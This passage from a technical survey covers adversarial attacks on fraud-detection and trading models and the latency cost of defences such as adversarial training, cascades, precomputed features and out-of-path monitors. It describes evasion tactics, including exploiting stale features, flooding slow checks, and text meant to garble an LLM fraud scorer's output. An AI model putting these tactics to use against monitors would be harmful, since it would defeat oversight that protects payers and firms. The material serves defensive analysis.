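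They tested this on IEEE-CIS against an attacker who could spend $10 per payment. Under attack, the accuracy of one set of boosted trees rose from 53.9 to 78.5 percent, though it fell from 81.2 to 79.3 percent without an attack. Preparing the groups took 9.5 minutes. On a set of bank applications, accuracy without an attack fell more, from 74.1 to 68.1 percent.

Because almost all payments are genuine, even a small rise in false alarms can be expensive. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in accuracy can cost some companies more than the attacks would.

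### Attacks that were not in the training data

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the changes its designers included. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained models on about 396,000 Lending Club loans and let the attacker change only fields such as income, debts and the purpose of the loan. Besides PGD, they used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, and a crude attack that sets random fields to extreme values. The table shows the share of defaults caught by one of their neural networks, a transformer.

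| Training data | No attack | PGD | DeepFool | Random extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| With PGD examples | 73.9% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| With a mixture of attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

After training on PGD examples, the model caught more of the disguised defaults than of the undisguised ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that PGD shifts the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. An attacker who makes smaller or less regular changes wouldn't leave this pattern. The DeepFool results are better evidence of robustness because DeepFool's examples have no fixed shift.

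Training on PGD examples gave no protection against random extreme values. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even results, but the mixture contained every attack used in the test, so the table doesn't show how the model would handle a new one. The linear model gained less from adversarial training than the two neural networks did. Some of the fastest trading firms use linear models for their speed, so adversarial training may help those firms least.

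Training against one attack can also make another more effective. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) repeatedly added evading examples while building a set of trees, without losing accuracy on images of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues point out that this protected the model against changes to a few inputs but weakened it against small changes to many. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a tree model retrained on examples from one attack became slightly easier to fool with another.

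This kind of training doesn't address some attacks. For example, a model trained only to give correct answers can still be vulnerable to a latency attack.

### The cost of retraining

Niewzwaag and colleagues advise lenders to retrain periodically as applicants find new ways to manipulate their data. If a model trains in two hours, adding a ten-step search for attacks during training would extend that to about 22 hours, and a company that retrains daily would have only two hours left to test the result. Training against a mixture of attacks could take even longer. Retraining less often or using fewer search steps would save time but leave the model less prepared for new attacks.

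Attackers have much less work to do than defenders, who have to retrain and retest a whole model. Nehemya and colleagues computed their perturbation from only 120 samples. With fraud models, a company may also not learn for weeks which payments were fraudulent, so the newest tricks are missing from its training data. Robust trees are easier to keep up to date, since a Groot forest trains in seconds on a small sample. But someone still has to notice when the price of a stolen card falls or a new disguise appears, and change the assumptions before the next training run.

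## Making room with precomputation, faster models and cascades

Adversarial training does not slow decisions, but it protects only against attacks its designers foresaw. A firm that also wants a detector, a second model or a longer payment history has to fit it within the time limit. The firm can do part of the work before the payment or price change arrives, choose calculations that its computers run quickly, shrink the model or move it to faster chips, or save the slow work for uncertain cases. Each method introduces its own weakness.

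### Calculating features in advance

A payment that otherwise looks harmless may be suspicious because the buyer shares a delivery address with three earlier frauds. Companies store such links in a graph, a network that connects payments to the addresses, devices, phone numbers and accounts involved. A graph neural network passes information along these links so that a payment's score reflects what happened to its neighbours, but searching the graph for those neighbours takes time.

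*BRIGHT* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) splits this work in two, using payment records from the online marketplace eBay. Once a day, a large network summarises the history of each address, device and account as a list of numbers and stores it. When a payment arrives, a small network looks up the stored numbers and combines them with the payment's details. The table shows the time per payment in milliseconds on a GPU.

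| Step | All work at decision time | Histories summarised in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the graph | 114.42 | none |
| Fetching stored data | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Preparing the payment's details | 51.88 | 51.70 |
| Running the network | 15.26 | 1.94 |
| Average total | 181.64 | 53.70 |
| p99 total | 251.35 | 72.57 |

Skipping the graph search accounts for about nine-tenths of the average time saved. The faster version took only 1.5 milliseconds longer than a decision-tree model that ignored the graph, and it ranked frauds somewhat better.

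But a thief who starts using a new device in the morning has a clean record until the next daily update. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that payment fraud calls for more frequent updates. These take a lot of computation, because one new payment can change the numbers for its neighbours and their neighbours. *Ripple* (2025) reports that recalculating after a batch of changes took 3 to 100 milliseconds on one graph, and 150 milliseconds to 17 seconds on another with 2.5 million nodes and 123 million links. According to *Incremental GNN Embedding Computation on Streaming Graphs* (2026), many companies therefore recalculate only at intervals and miss what happens in between.

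A published response time may not include precomputation. *Hybrid LSTM-Graph Neural Framework for Robust Financial Fraud Detection and Adversarial Resilience* (2026) reports a fraud model that responds in under 100 milliseconds, but the researchers had computed its graph features beforehand. To use the model on live payments, a company would also need a way to keep those features up to date.

Simple totals are much easier to keep current. To update a card's spending over the past week, a program adds the new payment and drops those more than a week old. *FeatInsight* (2025) describes a bank that handles about 4.5 million transactions a day and keeps such running totals in memory. The bank's fraud model uses more than 700 features.

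### What stale values cost

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, measured how much money is lost by using old features, using 1.85 million card transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA. Their model saved 190,000 euros compared with the bank's existing system. When they refreshed the card histories only every 35 days, it saved 123,000 euros, about a third less. With weekly updates, the benefits stayed close to the original level. A customer's habits change slowly, so last week's summary is still a good guide to what is normal for a card.

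That result covers past fraud by thieves who probably didn't know the refresh schedule. A thief who knows it can finish before the next update. *STAG* (2023) points out that fraudsters typically make a series of payments and withdraw the money quickly, so a company should recognise them from the first few payments, preferably within seconds. The payer Han and colleagues observed switching cards and devices succeeded within 120 seconds, too fast for an hourly update to help.

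In *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, Amit Rajula works out how old a stored value can be. Suppose the data reach the system L seconds late, the system recalculates the feature every W seconds, and reading it takes d seconds. Then

L + d ≤ age ≤ L + W + d.

One of Rajula's test features had L = 15 and W = 10, with a negligible d, so its value was always between 15 and 25 seconds old. A thief who makes five payments in ten seconds can complete them all before the first affects this feature. Recalculating it more often wouldn't help, because the data arrive 15 seconds late.

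Attackers may also be able to make the values older. Rajula simulated a system that could recalculate 20 features a second and replaced any value that was too old with the last acceptable one. At low load, 0.4 percent of its decisions were wrong. When recalculation requests arrived faster than the system could handle them, they queued and the error rate rose to 92 percent. A fraudster with many cheap accounts might cause such an overload by making small payments. A version that waited for fresh values made far fewer mistakes, but in a related test it delayed some requests by several seconds, which is too long for a company with a 250-millisecond limit.

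The 92 percent figure comes from artificial data and a fixed decision rule, so it shows how suddenly such a system can fail rather than how many errors a real company would make. Rajula also built the system with real database software and tightened the age limit until values became too old to use. Errors rose to 35 percent at the predicted point.

The comparison also revealed a timing mistake that other testers could easily make. In the simulation, the system recalculated one feature every second and the test read it just after each update, so the feature never seemed too old. On the real system, where the two clocks weren't synchronised, it was too old for 60 percent of requests at the same age limit. The simulation gave almost the same figure once Rajula randomised the timing of the reads.

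A company can combine graph summaries, computed overnight to describe long-term habits, with live counters for things a thief can change within minutes, such as the number of cards tried on one device. The counters need enough spare capacity to keep up during an attack.

### Calculations that run quickly

A model that does more arithmetic can run faster than one that does less. In *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction*, Hedges (2026) compared forecasting models on ten days of order-book data for five Finnish shares. A typical model from one family of decision trees needed 528 counted operations per forecast and took 4.34 milliseconds. A typical model from another family needed 12,276 operations, about 23 times as many, but ran about 15 times faster, taking 0.281 milliseconds. A neural network with almost 21 million operations took 1.20 milliseconds, so it was also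 faster than the first tree model.

The count leaves out the time spent moving data through memory and starting each step in the software. A processor handles one large block of multiplications more efficiently than a long series of small steps. A firm may therefore gain more time by changing its software than by simplifying its model. The faster trees could score 15 noisy copies of an input, enough for a small vote, in the 4.34 milliseconds the slower trees needed.

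However, a design with a faster typical time may have worse slow cases. Hedges built a neural network for speed, and on an ordinary processor its median time was 1.60 milliseconds, compared with 2.10 for an existing design. Its p99 latency was higher, at 2.99 milliseconds against 2.79. A firm with a strict deadline might prefer the existing design. Hedges ran these tests on a laptop, so the firm would have to repeat them on its own machines.

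Engineers also convert trained models into formats that run faster or on more kinds of machine. Abolfadl tested one such conversion on the decision-tree model in his simulated money-laundering system. The original software added up the trees' outputs as 64-bit numbers, while the converted version used 32 bits and so rounded more coarsely. The average score changed by only 0.00000007, but the system raised an alert at a score of 0.000398, and many payments were close to that threshold. The conversion changed the decision on 774 of the 303,129 test payments. All of them became alerts, which raised the total number of alerts by 12 percent, from 6,458 to 7,232.

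Abolfadl kept the original version in use. An average score difference would have hidden the problem, so engineers need to compare decisions at the threshold they actually use. A company that has tested a model's resistance to attack has to repeat those tests after converting it, because attackers look for inputs near the threshold.

### Smaller models

Engineers can shrink a model by storing its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. The computer can then fetch and multiply them faster, but the rounding may make the model's answers worse. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with HFTBench, a trading simulation for language models that replays the prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares on 5 August 2024. When a trading opportunity appears, the simulator gives better prices to models that produce a trading decision sooner.

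The table shows results for two model sizes. The versions described as partly 4-bit use 8 bits in their other layers.

| Parameters | Precision | Response time | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16-bit | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |
| 14 billion | 8-bit | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| 14 billion | 20% of layers 4-bit | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 14 billion | 40% of layers 4-bit | 623 ms | 12.93% |
| 14 billion | 60% of layers 4-bit | 558 ms | 0.00% |
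| 7 billion | 16-bit | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7 billion | 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.94% |
| 7 billion | 10% of layers 4-bit | 386 ms | −7.25% |

Mild compression helped the larger model because it sped up responses without making decisions much worse. Heavier compression halved the return, and compressing further made the model unusable. The smaller model was faster than every profitable version of the larger one but lost money at every precision.

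These returns come from two shares on a single day, when stock markets around the world fell sharply. Kang and colleagues also chose the compression level that performed best on that day, so a different level might perform better on other days. Even the best version took 713 milliseconds, about 70,000 times the usual winning margin in the London races. Despite the name HFTBench, the results are more relevant to slower trading, where a model has time to read news or reason about a price.

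Going from 16 to 8 bits saved the larger model half a second, and a firm could use some of that time for a detector or a second opinion. But Kang and colleagues didn't test the compressed models on inputs that an attacker had altered. A firm would have to check that the compressed model was no easier to fool before counting the saved time as a gain for security.

### Neural networks on trading chips

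Firms that race for orders need much faster hardware, such as FPGAs. *FinHardBench* (2026) cites times of 36 to 56 nanoseconds for decoding exchange messages on these chips and 26 to 209 nanoseconds for handling the order book. Physicists also run neural networks on FPGAs, because some of their instruments need decisions in less than a microsecond. In *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics* (2018), Duarte, Han and colleagues ran a small network that classifies the debris of particle collisions in about 100 nanoseconds. A paper on nuclear fusion, *Low latency optical-based mode tracking with machine learning deployed on FPGAs* (2023), gives a range of 100 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds for networks on such chips.

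If a trading model were as small as the particle-physics network, decoding, order-book handling and the forecast would together take about 160 to 370 nanoseconds. A detector of the same size would add 100 nanoseconds if it ran after the model, and less if it ran alongside. The simplest detector that Devos and colleagues timed on an ordinary processor took 16 to 42 microseconds. A delay of 100 nanoseconds would have changed few of the London races, where the usual margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, but those races took place in 2015 and today's margins may be smaller. No one seems to have shown that a network this small can recognise an attack on a trading model.

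Special chips are also harder to change. According to *FinHardBench*, a new exchange message format, trading signal or safety rule forces engineers to modify the circuit design, rebuild it, check that signals still arrive on time, and reinstall it. A firm that discovers an attack in the evening could retrain an ordinary model overnight but might not finish a new circuit by morning. A design that reads the model's parameters from memory would make retraining easier, but a new kind of detector would still need new circuitry.

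Programmable network switches place tighter limits on a program's memory, its number of processing steps and the operations it can use. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* describes an earlier attempt by the same researchers to save space by feeding individual order messages to the model without keeping an order book. The model's predictions were little better than random guesses. The switch therefore has to maintain the order book as well as run the model, which leaves less room for a defence.

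### Cascades

The same researchers worked around the switch's limits with a cascade. A small model on the switch makes the prediction when its confidence is high enough, and the rest of the messages go to a larger model on a server. On average, the switch handled about 45 percent of the messages, which carried 38 percent of the potential transaction value. The error rate changed by only about 3 percent compared with using the server for everything.

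If the fast model takes t₁, the slow one takes t₂, and the fast model passes on a share q of the cases, then

average time = t₁ + q·t₂

time for a case passed on = t₁ + t₂.

Suppose a payment company runs every payment through a tree model as fast as Abolfadl's (0.42 milliseconds) and passes 5 percent of them on to a model as slow as Ant International's (46.66 milliseconds). The average time is 0.42 + 0.05 × 46.66 = 2.75 milliseconds. But a payment that goes to the slow model takes 0.42 + 46.66 = 47.08 milliseconds, slightly longer than if the company had used only that model.

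If 5 percent of payments go to the slow model, the p99 latency also stays at tens of milliseconds, because those payments include nearly all of the slowest 1 percent. The company has to allow for both models in its time limit, just as if every payment went through both. The cascade does save computing power. Because only one payment in 20 reaches the slow model, the company could run that model on 20 noisy copies of each of those payments with about as much computing as running it once on every payment. With enough processors to run the copies side by side, this would take little more time than a single run.

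Average response time can be misleading in a trading race. If the server takes ten times as long as the switch and receives 55 percent of the messages, a cascade cuts the average from ten times the switch's time to 6.5 times. But when the switch passes a message on, the firm responds later than a rival that sends everything straight to its server.

### Attacks on the first model

An attacker who gets a confident approval from the fast model avoids the slow one. Suppose the fast model sends 40 percent of disguised frauds to the slow model and approves the rest. If the slow model catches 90 percent of those it receives, the cascade catches only 0.40 × 0.90 = 36 percent of all disguised frauds. A perfect slow model would raise that to only 40 percent.

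Confidence is a poor guide to which inputs need a second look, because adversarial examples often make a network confident in the wrong answer, as Hong and colleagues found. A company can instead send payments to the slow model for reasons that a thief can't easily avoid, such as a large amount going to a new recipient. It can also send a random sample. In the example, sending a random 10 percent of approved payments would catch another 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.4 percent of the disguised frauds and show the company what its fast model was missing. Adversarial training is probably most useful on the fast model, since that model decides most cases alone.

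The opposite attack floods the slow model with cases that look uncertain. In the earlier example, 50,000 extra payments doubled the load on the slower check. The delay can grow by much more than that. For a single processor with random arrivals and varying processing times, a standard formula gives the average time, including the wait, as

s / (1 − u),

where s is the average processing time and u is the share of time the processor is busy. With s = 47 milliseconds and the processor busy 45 percent of the time, a payment takes about 85 milliseconds. If the load doubles, the processor is busy 90 percent of the time and the average rises to 470 milliseconds.

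Spare processors help, and so does limiting how many slow checks one device or merchant can trigger. Enforcing that limit requires an up-to-date count of recent attempts. Some companies instead send uncertain payments to human reviewers, whom an attacker can overload much more easily.

A trading firm could face a more targeted version, in which a rival places an order just before a race to make the switch's model uncertain. The firm's response would then have to go through the slower server, so the rival could win even if the server predicted correctly. Nobody appears to have tested this attack, and the rival would need a good idea of what makes the model uncertain.

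### A payment system with time to spare

Abolfadl's system seems to have plenty of time for defences when it runs a decision-tree model, with a p99 latency of 7.97 milliseconds against a self-imposed limit of 200. A graph neural network that kept a memory of each account's behaviour ranked suspicious payments far better, with a PR-AUC of 0.1717 compared with 0.0053, but he hadn't installed it in the live system or timed it there.

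The better ranking made little difference to the number of cases caught. When each model could raise 200 alerts a day, both found 40 of the 44 confirmed money-laundering payments in the test data. The expected cost was 19,997 euros per 10,000 payments with the graph model and 20,459 with the trees, a difference of about 2 percent. A simpler graph model had almost three times the trees' PR-AUC but found only 35 of the 44, and its expected cost was 2.6 times as high. A company deciding how to use spare milliseconds should therefore compare models at the number of alerts it can handle. The test data had only 44 confirmed cases, all from simulated payments, so the results don't show which model would be best for a bank.

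Abolfadl also precomputed part of the explanations that accompany alerts. Investigators need to know why the system flagged a payment, and European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about some fully automated decisions. The original method repeatedly changed a payment's links to earlier payments to see which affected the score. It took a median of 575.6 milliseconds, almost three times the time limit. Abolfadl trained a small model in advance to imitate the results, and running that model took 2.38 milliseconds.

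The quality of the fast explanations remains unclear. A typical payment among the 57 tested had only one link to choose from, so the two methods' lists of the five most important links could hardly differ, and they overlapped by 90 percent. Another score, which compared the order in which the methods ranked the links, showed no agreement, but it is also meaningless with only one link. Abolfadl reports both scores as uninformative. He would need to test payments with many links to find out how much accuracy the explanations lose by being faster.

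### A larger model in live payments

Ant International combined several of these methods to fit a larger model within its 120-millisecond limit. Engineers reduced the precision of the model's numbers and rewrote slow parts of the software. The system also looks up precomputed graph summaries, as Han and colleagues describe in their report on the Antom transformer.

In the company's randomised trial of about 28.2 million payments, both losses and chargebacks were lower with the new model. As a share of payment value, chargebacks were 37.74 percent lower than with the decision trees and 28.26 percent lower than with an older neural network.

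Han and colleagues ran the trial for small and medium-sized merchants in two stages. From June to early August 2026, the three models scored payments without intervening, because a blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback that would help show whether it was fraudulent. Each model's riskiest 0.5 percent of payments contained 29.79 percent of the payments that turned out to be bad for the new model, 16.52 percent for the older neural network and 7.39 percent for the trees. From August to mid-October, each model could intervene in 0.5 percent of its payments. Chargebacks were 28.28 percent lower with the new model than with the trees, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.69 to 42.38 percent.

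This is much stronger evidence than a test on old data, because real fraudsters could react to the models' decisions. But the company counted chargebacks only until 25 October, 11 to 83 days after the payments in the second stage, and some chargebacks arrive months later. The trial may also overstate the new model's advantage. If the new model rejected a thief's payment and the thief's next attempt went to the trees, the resulting loss would count against the trees. Thieves could not retry on the weaker model if every payment went through the new one, so the company's total losses might fall by less than the trial suggests.

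The trial also does not show how much of the gain came from the model's size, because the new model learned from millions of unlabelled payment histories, while the trees used hand-made risk indicators. The company's two papers report the same results and response times for models of very different sizes. *TRIDENT-Seq* describes a network with 93 million parameters, while the Antom report describes a model that has about 7 billion and uses 1.7 billion of them for each task. The smaller network may be one component of the larger model, since both learn from payment histories in the same way.

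The new model also depends on a history of past payments. About 77 percent of the small-merchant payments in the offline test data had no such history. The remaining 23 percent accounted for 85.5 percent of the risk, which helps explain why the model did well. But a fraudster who learned this could open new accounts or use cards the company had never seen, leaving the model with no history to examine, however much time it had.

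## Monitoring models outside the decision path

A company can run its slow checks after sending a decision. Once the model has scored a payment or chosen an order, the program sends the decision and puts a copy of the inputs, score and action in a queue. Other computers read the queue and can spend seconds or hours on each case. Making the copy takes very little time, but the program must never wait for the monitor, so it has to discard copies when the queue is full. An attacker who floods the system with payments may therefore leave gaps in the monitor's records.

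Explaining a score can take much longer than computing it. In *Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026), scoring a payment took 1.2 milliseconds, and working out which features had influenced the score most took 18.5 milliseconds. Wang also warns that an employee with administrator access may be able to delete the records that a monitor relies on, so the system writes each score and explanation to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single administrator can rewrite. Confirmation takes three to five seconds, which is far too long for a card payment but would be acceptable for a copy of the record.

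### The loss before a response

Such a monitor can only limit the harm from an attack, so the speed of the response matters:

loss before the response = harmful decisions per minute × average loss × (minutes to detect + minutes to react)

In a hypothetical example, a thief gets six fraudulent payments a minute past the model, and each costs the company $50. The monitor raises an alarm after 10 minutes, and an engineer takes another 20 to add a rule that blocks the payments. The loss is 6 × $50 × (10 + 20) = $9,000. An alarm after one minute would save only $2,700, because the engineer's response takes up 20 of the 30 minutes. If the company learned of the attack only from customers ten days later, it would lose about $4.3 million.

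The formula assumes a steady rate of attack. Tax and colleagues point out that fraudsters tend to repeat a successful method more and more often, so the loss may grow faster than the formula predicts. A trading program can send hundreds of orders before anyone reads an alarm, so trading firms also use automatic stops, some of which the law requires.

### Drift tests on inputs and scores

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in what the data mean, that makes a trained model less accurate. A drift test compares recent inputs or scores with those from an earlier period. It can run within minutes because it doesn't need to know which payments were fraudulent. According to Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, financial companies most often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and calculate

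PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the recent share of payments in band i and qᵢ is the earlier share. Companies typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant change.

Suppose 90 percent of last month's payments had low scores, 8 percent medium and 2 percent high. Today the shares are 80, 14 and 6 percent. The PSI is 0.012 + 0.034 + 0.044 = 0.09, less than half the usual alarm level, although the share of high scores has tripled. The index is even less sensitive to a rise in fraud, because fraud is rare. If frauds rose from one payment in 1,000 to three, and the model gave every extra fraud a high score, the PSI would be about 0.0002.

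Solozobov tested drift monitoring on the IEEE-CIS dataset of online payments. He trained a simple linear model on the first 30 days, then monitored its inputs, scores and uncertainty over five later 30-day periods. When he added random noise to three inputs, the monitors detected a change in all five periods. When he left the inputs unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as genuine, the monitors detected no change in any period.

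The second result was certain in advance, because the monitors never see the labels. It still matters in practice, because a fraudster who learns to imitate honest payments changes which payments are fraudulent without visibly changing the inputs. The first result probably overstates how well the monitors work. The noise affected payments in general, whereas a fraudster alters only their own. Even the weakest noise was also three times the largest change that the FraudBench attack could make to a field.

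### Trial models and sampled checks

A company can also compare the model in use with another one. In shadow mode, a new model scores every payment, but the decision system does not use its scores. Engineers can see whether the new model runs reliably and where its scores differ from those of the current model. Tax and colleagues also describe canary testing, in which the new model makes decisions for a small group of users while engineers watch the results closely.

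A shadow trial gives little evidence of how a model will cope with attackers, because fraudsters have no reason to adapt to a model that blocks nothing. Disagreement between the shadow and live models can reveal some changes that drift tests miss, but not an attack that fools both. Nehemya and colleagues, for example, fooled similar trading networks with the same altered prices.

Sampling lets a company use defences that are too slow to run on every payment. A company that handles a million payments a day could, for example, run a 4.7-second check with 100 noisy copies on a random 1 percent of them in about 13 hours of processor time. The sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one payment from an attack of 100 payments, but only an 18 percent chance for an attack of 20. The check would still have to recognise the sampled payment as suspicious.

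Waiting also provides evidence that didn't exist when the company made the decision. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) trained a network on more than 30 million real transactions to judge a payment from the earlier and later payments on the same card. A single purchase abroad may look suspicious, but several more in the same country suggest a holiday. The network detected fraud better than one that saw only earlier payments. More than 90 percent of the stolen cards had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 70 percent had at least three. Some of those transactions were also fraudulent, so a company may lose more money while it waits for better evidence.

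### Waiting for confirmed outcomes

Drift tests and trial models can show that something has changed, but a company needs confirmed outcomes to know whether its decisions were wrong. Label delay is the time it takes to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the company had blocked only 1 percent of stolen cards an hour after the first fraud, 30 percent after a day, and most within a week to ten days. Weeks after the payment, some cardholders reported frauds that nobody had suspected.

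Part of this delay depends on how soon customers notice a theft. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) reports a survey of victims in which 75 people had discovered the fraud on a statement and 53 through a notification, but those who got notifications found out sooner. A company can therefore shorten the label delay by sending a message after each payment, which adds nothing to the decision path.

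Trading models get their labels almost at once, since a ten-second forecast can be checked ten seconds later, but the results are noisy. One of the networks that Goldblum and colleagues attacked was right 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. If an attack removed that advantage, the firm would need about 850 forecasts, or almost two and a half hours of trading, before the drop in accuracy was large enough that chance alone would produce it only about one time in 40. The strongest attack cut accuracy to 7.2 percent, which would stand out after about 11 forecasts, or less than two minutes. Both estimates assume that errors in successive forecasts are independent. An attacker who fools the model only occasionally could stay hidden for much longer.

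### Learning only from suspicious payments

Companies usually investigate the payments that look most suspicious, which biases what they learn. If the model gives disguised frauds low scores, nobody investigates them, and the next training run may treat them as genuine payments. Blocked payments can't lead to a chargeback, so companies may also never learn whether those were fraudulent.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, warns that investigating only the most suspicious cases can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing cases at random, with a higher chance for those the model rates as more likely to be fraudulent. In contrast, *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) found, according to Tax and colleagues, that a model learned most when investigators simply chose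 the payments with the highest scores.

The difference may arise because cardholders later report many frauds that nobody investigated, while an insurer may never discover a false claim that it paid without an investigation. The card study uses the cardholders' reports to train a second model alongside the one trained on investigators' findings.

Random audits can reveal frauds that the model considers harmless, but a company needs many of them. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one approved payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it would have to audit about 3,000 random payments and find no fraud. The results also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels alone can never guarantee the current fraud rate, because nothing in them limits what fraudsters do next. Deng's method therefore adds an allowance for change and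 lets a company approve a group of payments automatically only if

highest plausible fraud rate in the audits + allowed change per day × average age of the labels ≤ the company's limit.

Suppose the limit is 1 percent, the upper estimate from the audits is 0.6 percent, and the company allows for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day. If the labels are 20 days old on average, the total is 0.8 percent and automatic approval can continue. At 50 days, the total is 1.1 percent and the payments go to human reviewers. In Deng's tests on three datasets, the system decided 67 to 84 percent of cases automatically with this method, but those figures assume no change, and a new attack could use up the company's allowance in an afternoon.

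A company can learn about the payments it would otherwise block by approving a small random share of them, but this lets some fraud through. A trading firm can learn about the trades it declines more cheaply, by watching the price afterwards. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) uses this approach for trades on decentralised exchanges, which run as programs on a blockchain. The observed price is only an approximation, because making the trade might have moved it.

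### SR-Fraud: rules from confirmed errors

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) combines a fixed scoring model with a slower learning process and reports a test of the system on payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The scoring model is a language model that reads the current payment, up to 15 earlier ones by the same user and a summary of recent activity. It returns a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks payments at level 4 or 5. A short list of rules, which adds almost no time, can turn a 3 into a block or a 4 into an approval.

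A language model runs once a week outside the decision path. It analyses confirmed errors and suggests payment amounts and other conditions that new rules might use. An ordinary program combines these into candidate rules and checks them against confirmed outcomes. A rule that blocks more payments passes only if a cautious estimate of its precision, the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, is more than 1.15 times that of the scoring model. In the main test, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the program made 9,789 checks, and the system added eight rules and dropped two.

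Tan and colleagues also tried a version without a verifier, in which the language model wrote its lessons directly into its own instructions. This version blocked 14.8 percent of payments, compared with 6.1 percent for SR-Fraud, and its precision was much lower.

The test replayed nine weeks of payments and released each week's outcomes only after a two-week delay. The 16,140 payments included 813 frauds. The researchers kept all the confirmed frauds but only a sample of genuine payments, so the precision doesn't apply to live traffic. The table compares SR-Fraud with decision trees when each system blocked 982 payments. The figures are percentage-point differences from trees that were never retrained.

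| System | Precision | Share of frauds caught | Share of fraud value caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees retrained monthly | +3.8 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| SR-Fraud | +6.8 | +8.2 | +7.3 |

SR-Fraud's lead over the retrained trees was small enough to be due to chance. The rules clearly helped the language model, which caught 19.3 percentage points more of the fraud value with them than without. But the system had learned some rules from earlier data before the test, and the weekly updates during the test accounted for only 4.3 of those points.

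In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 small frauds. At its normal settings, SR-Fraud caught 41.7 percentage points more of them than the trees that were never retrained, and the language model without rules caught 38.4 points more than those trees. The weekly process, which runs outside the decision path, can't have learned from this attack, because the outcomes became available only after the test had ended. The scoring model, which runs inside the decision path, detected most of the frauds by comparing each payment with the user's recent activity.

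The system also lacked outcomes for blocked payments, so it used approved level-3 payments as a stand-in to estimate which level-4 payments it could safely release. With the true outcomes, it would have caught another 2.7 percent of all frauds, while blocking slightly more payments.

SR-Fraud took 1.45 seconds per payment on average, and one payment in ten took more than about two seconds. The tree-based models needed less than 0.1 seconds. Ant International's whole fraud check has to finish in 0.25 seconds, so a company with a similar limit couldn't use SR-Fraud before approving a payment. Tan and colleagues intend it only for risky or unclear cases that a faster model sends to it. A smaller language model on the researchers' own hardware had a median time of 0.74 seconds, while one that reasoned step by step took 47.3 seconds.

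The replay doesn't show how fraudsters would respond to the system. They might, for example, look for text that garbles the language model's answer, because the program approves a payment when it can't read the risk level.

### How exchanges and regulators look for manipulation

A trading firm that suspects fake orders usually can't see who sent them, but the exchange can, and regulators can follow a trader across several exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) requires exchanges to create a system that tracks orders across all share markets, from creation to cancellation or execution.

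The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) isn't designed to catch manipulation as it happens. Brokers must report their orders by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, according to CertFuel's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)*, a study guide for finance exams. At a U.S. Senate hearing nine years after the SEC first proposed the system, one speaker welcomed the decision to use slightly delayed, more accurate data instead of real-time data. The system was also slow to build, and small firms had until December 2021 to start reporting, according to the official website of the CAT NMS Plan, which governs it.

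Investigators look for spoofing by finding traders who repeatedly cancel large orders after trading a smaller one on the other side of the order book. A single episode proves little, because honest traders also cancel orders often. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, sends firms a monthly *Potential Manipulation Report* on possible spoofing and layering (placing fake orders at several prices). A broker may therefore learn of a customer's suspicious orders weeks after they misled other traders.

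Punishment takes years. Michael Coscia was convicted four years after his spoofing, and JPMorgan's settlement covered trading that went back 12 years. Such cases can't undo the victims' bad trades, but they may deter others because the penalties can include prison. *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison* (Appel, 2026) reports on a recent example.

The number of cases is a poor measure of how much manipulation occurs. Traders Magazine's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025* (2026) reports a sharp fall in CME Group's notices about disruptive trading. Traders may have manipulated the market less, or the exchange may have found it harder to catch them.

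### Telling an attack from ordinary change

Solozobov's monitors detected the noise he added by comparing each period with the same period without noise, but a real company has no noise-free copy of its data to compare against. Even without added noise, his measure of input stability fell from 0.95 in the first monitored period to 0.77 in the fifth, where 1 means no change. A company that saw only this decline couldn't tell whether fraudsters had caused it. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a company tests 52 inputs every hour, the number Solozobov monitored, and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it will get about 12 false alarms a day.

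The timing of a change in the data can help engineers tell fraud from ordinary causes. Tax and colleagues observe that changes to a shopping site tend to shift the data suddenly, while fraudsters usually shift it gradually as they repeat successful methods. Engineers can also check an alarm against the dates of software updates, holidays and sales. But the attack in the Coinbase data came in a sudden burst, and a fraudster could hide an attack by waiting for a busy sale.

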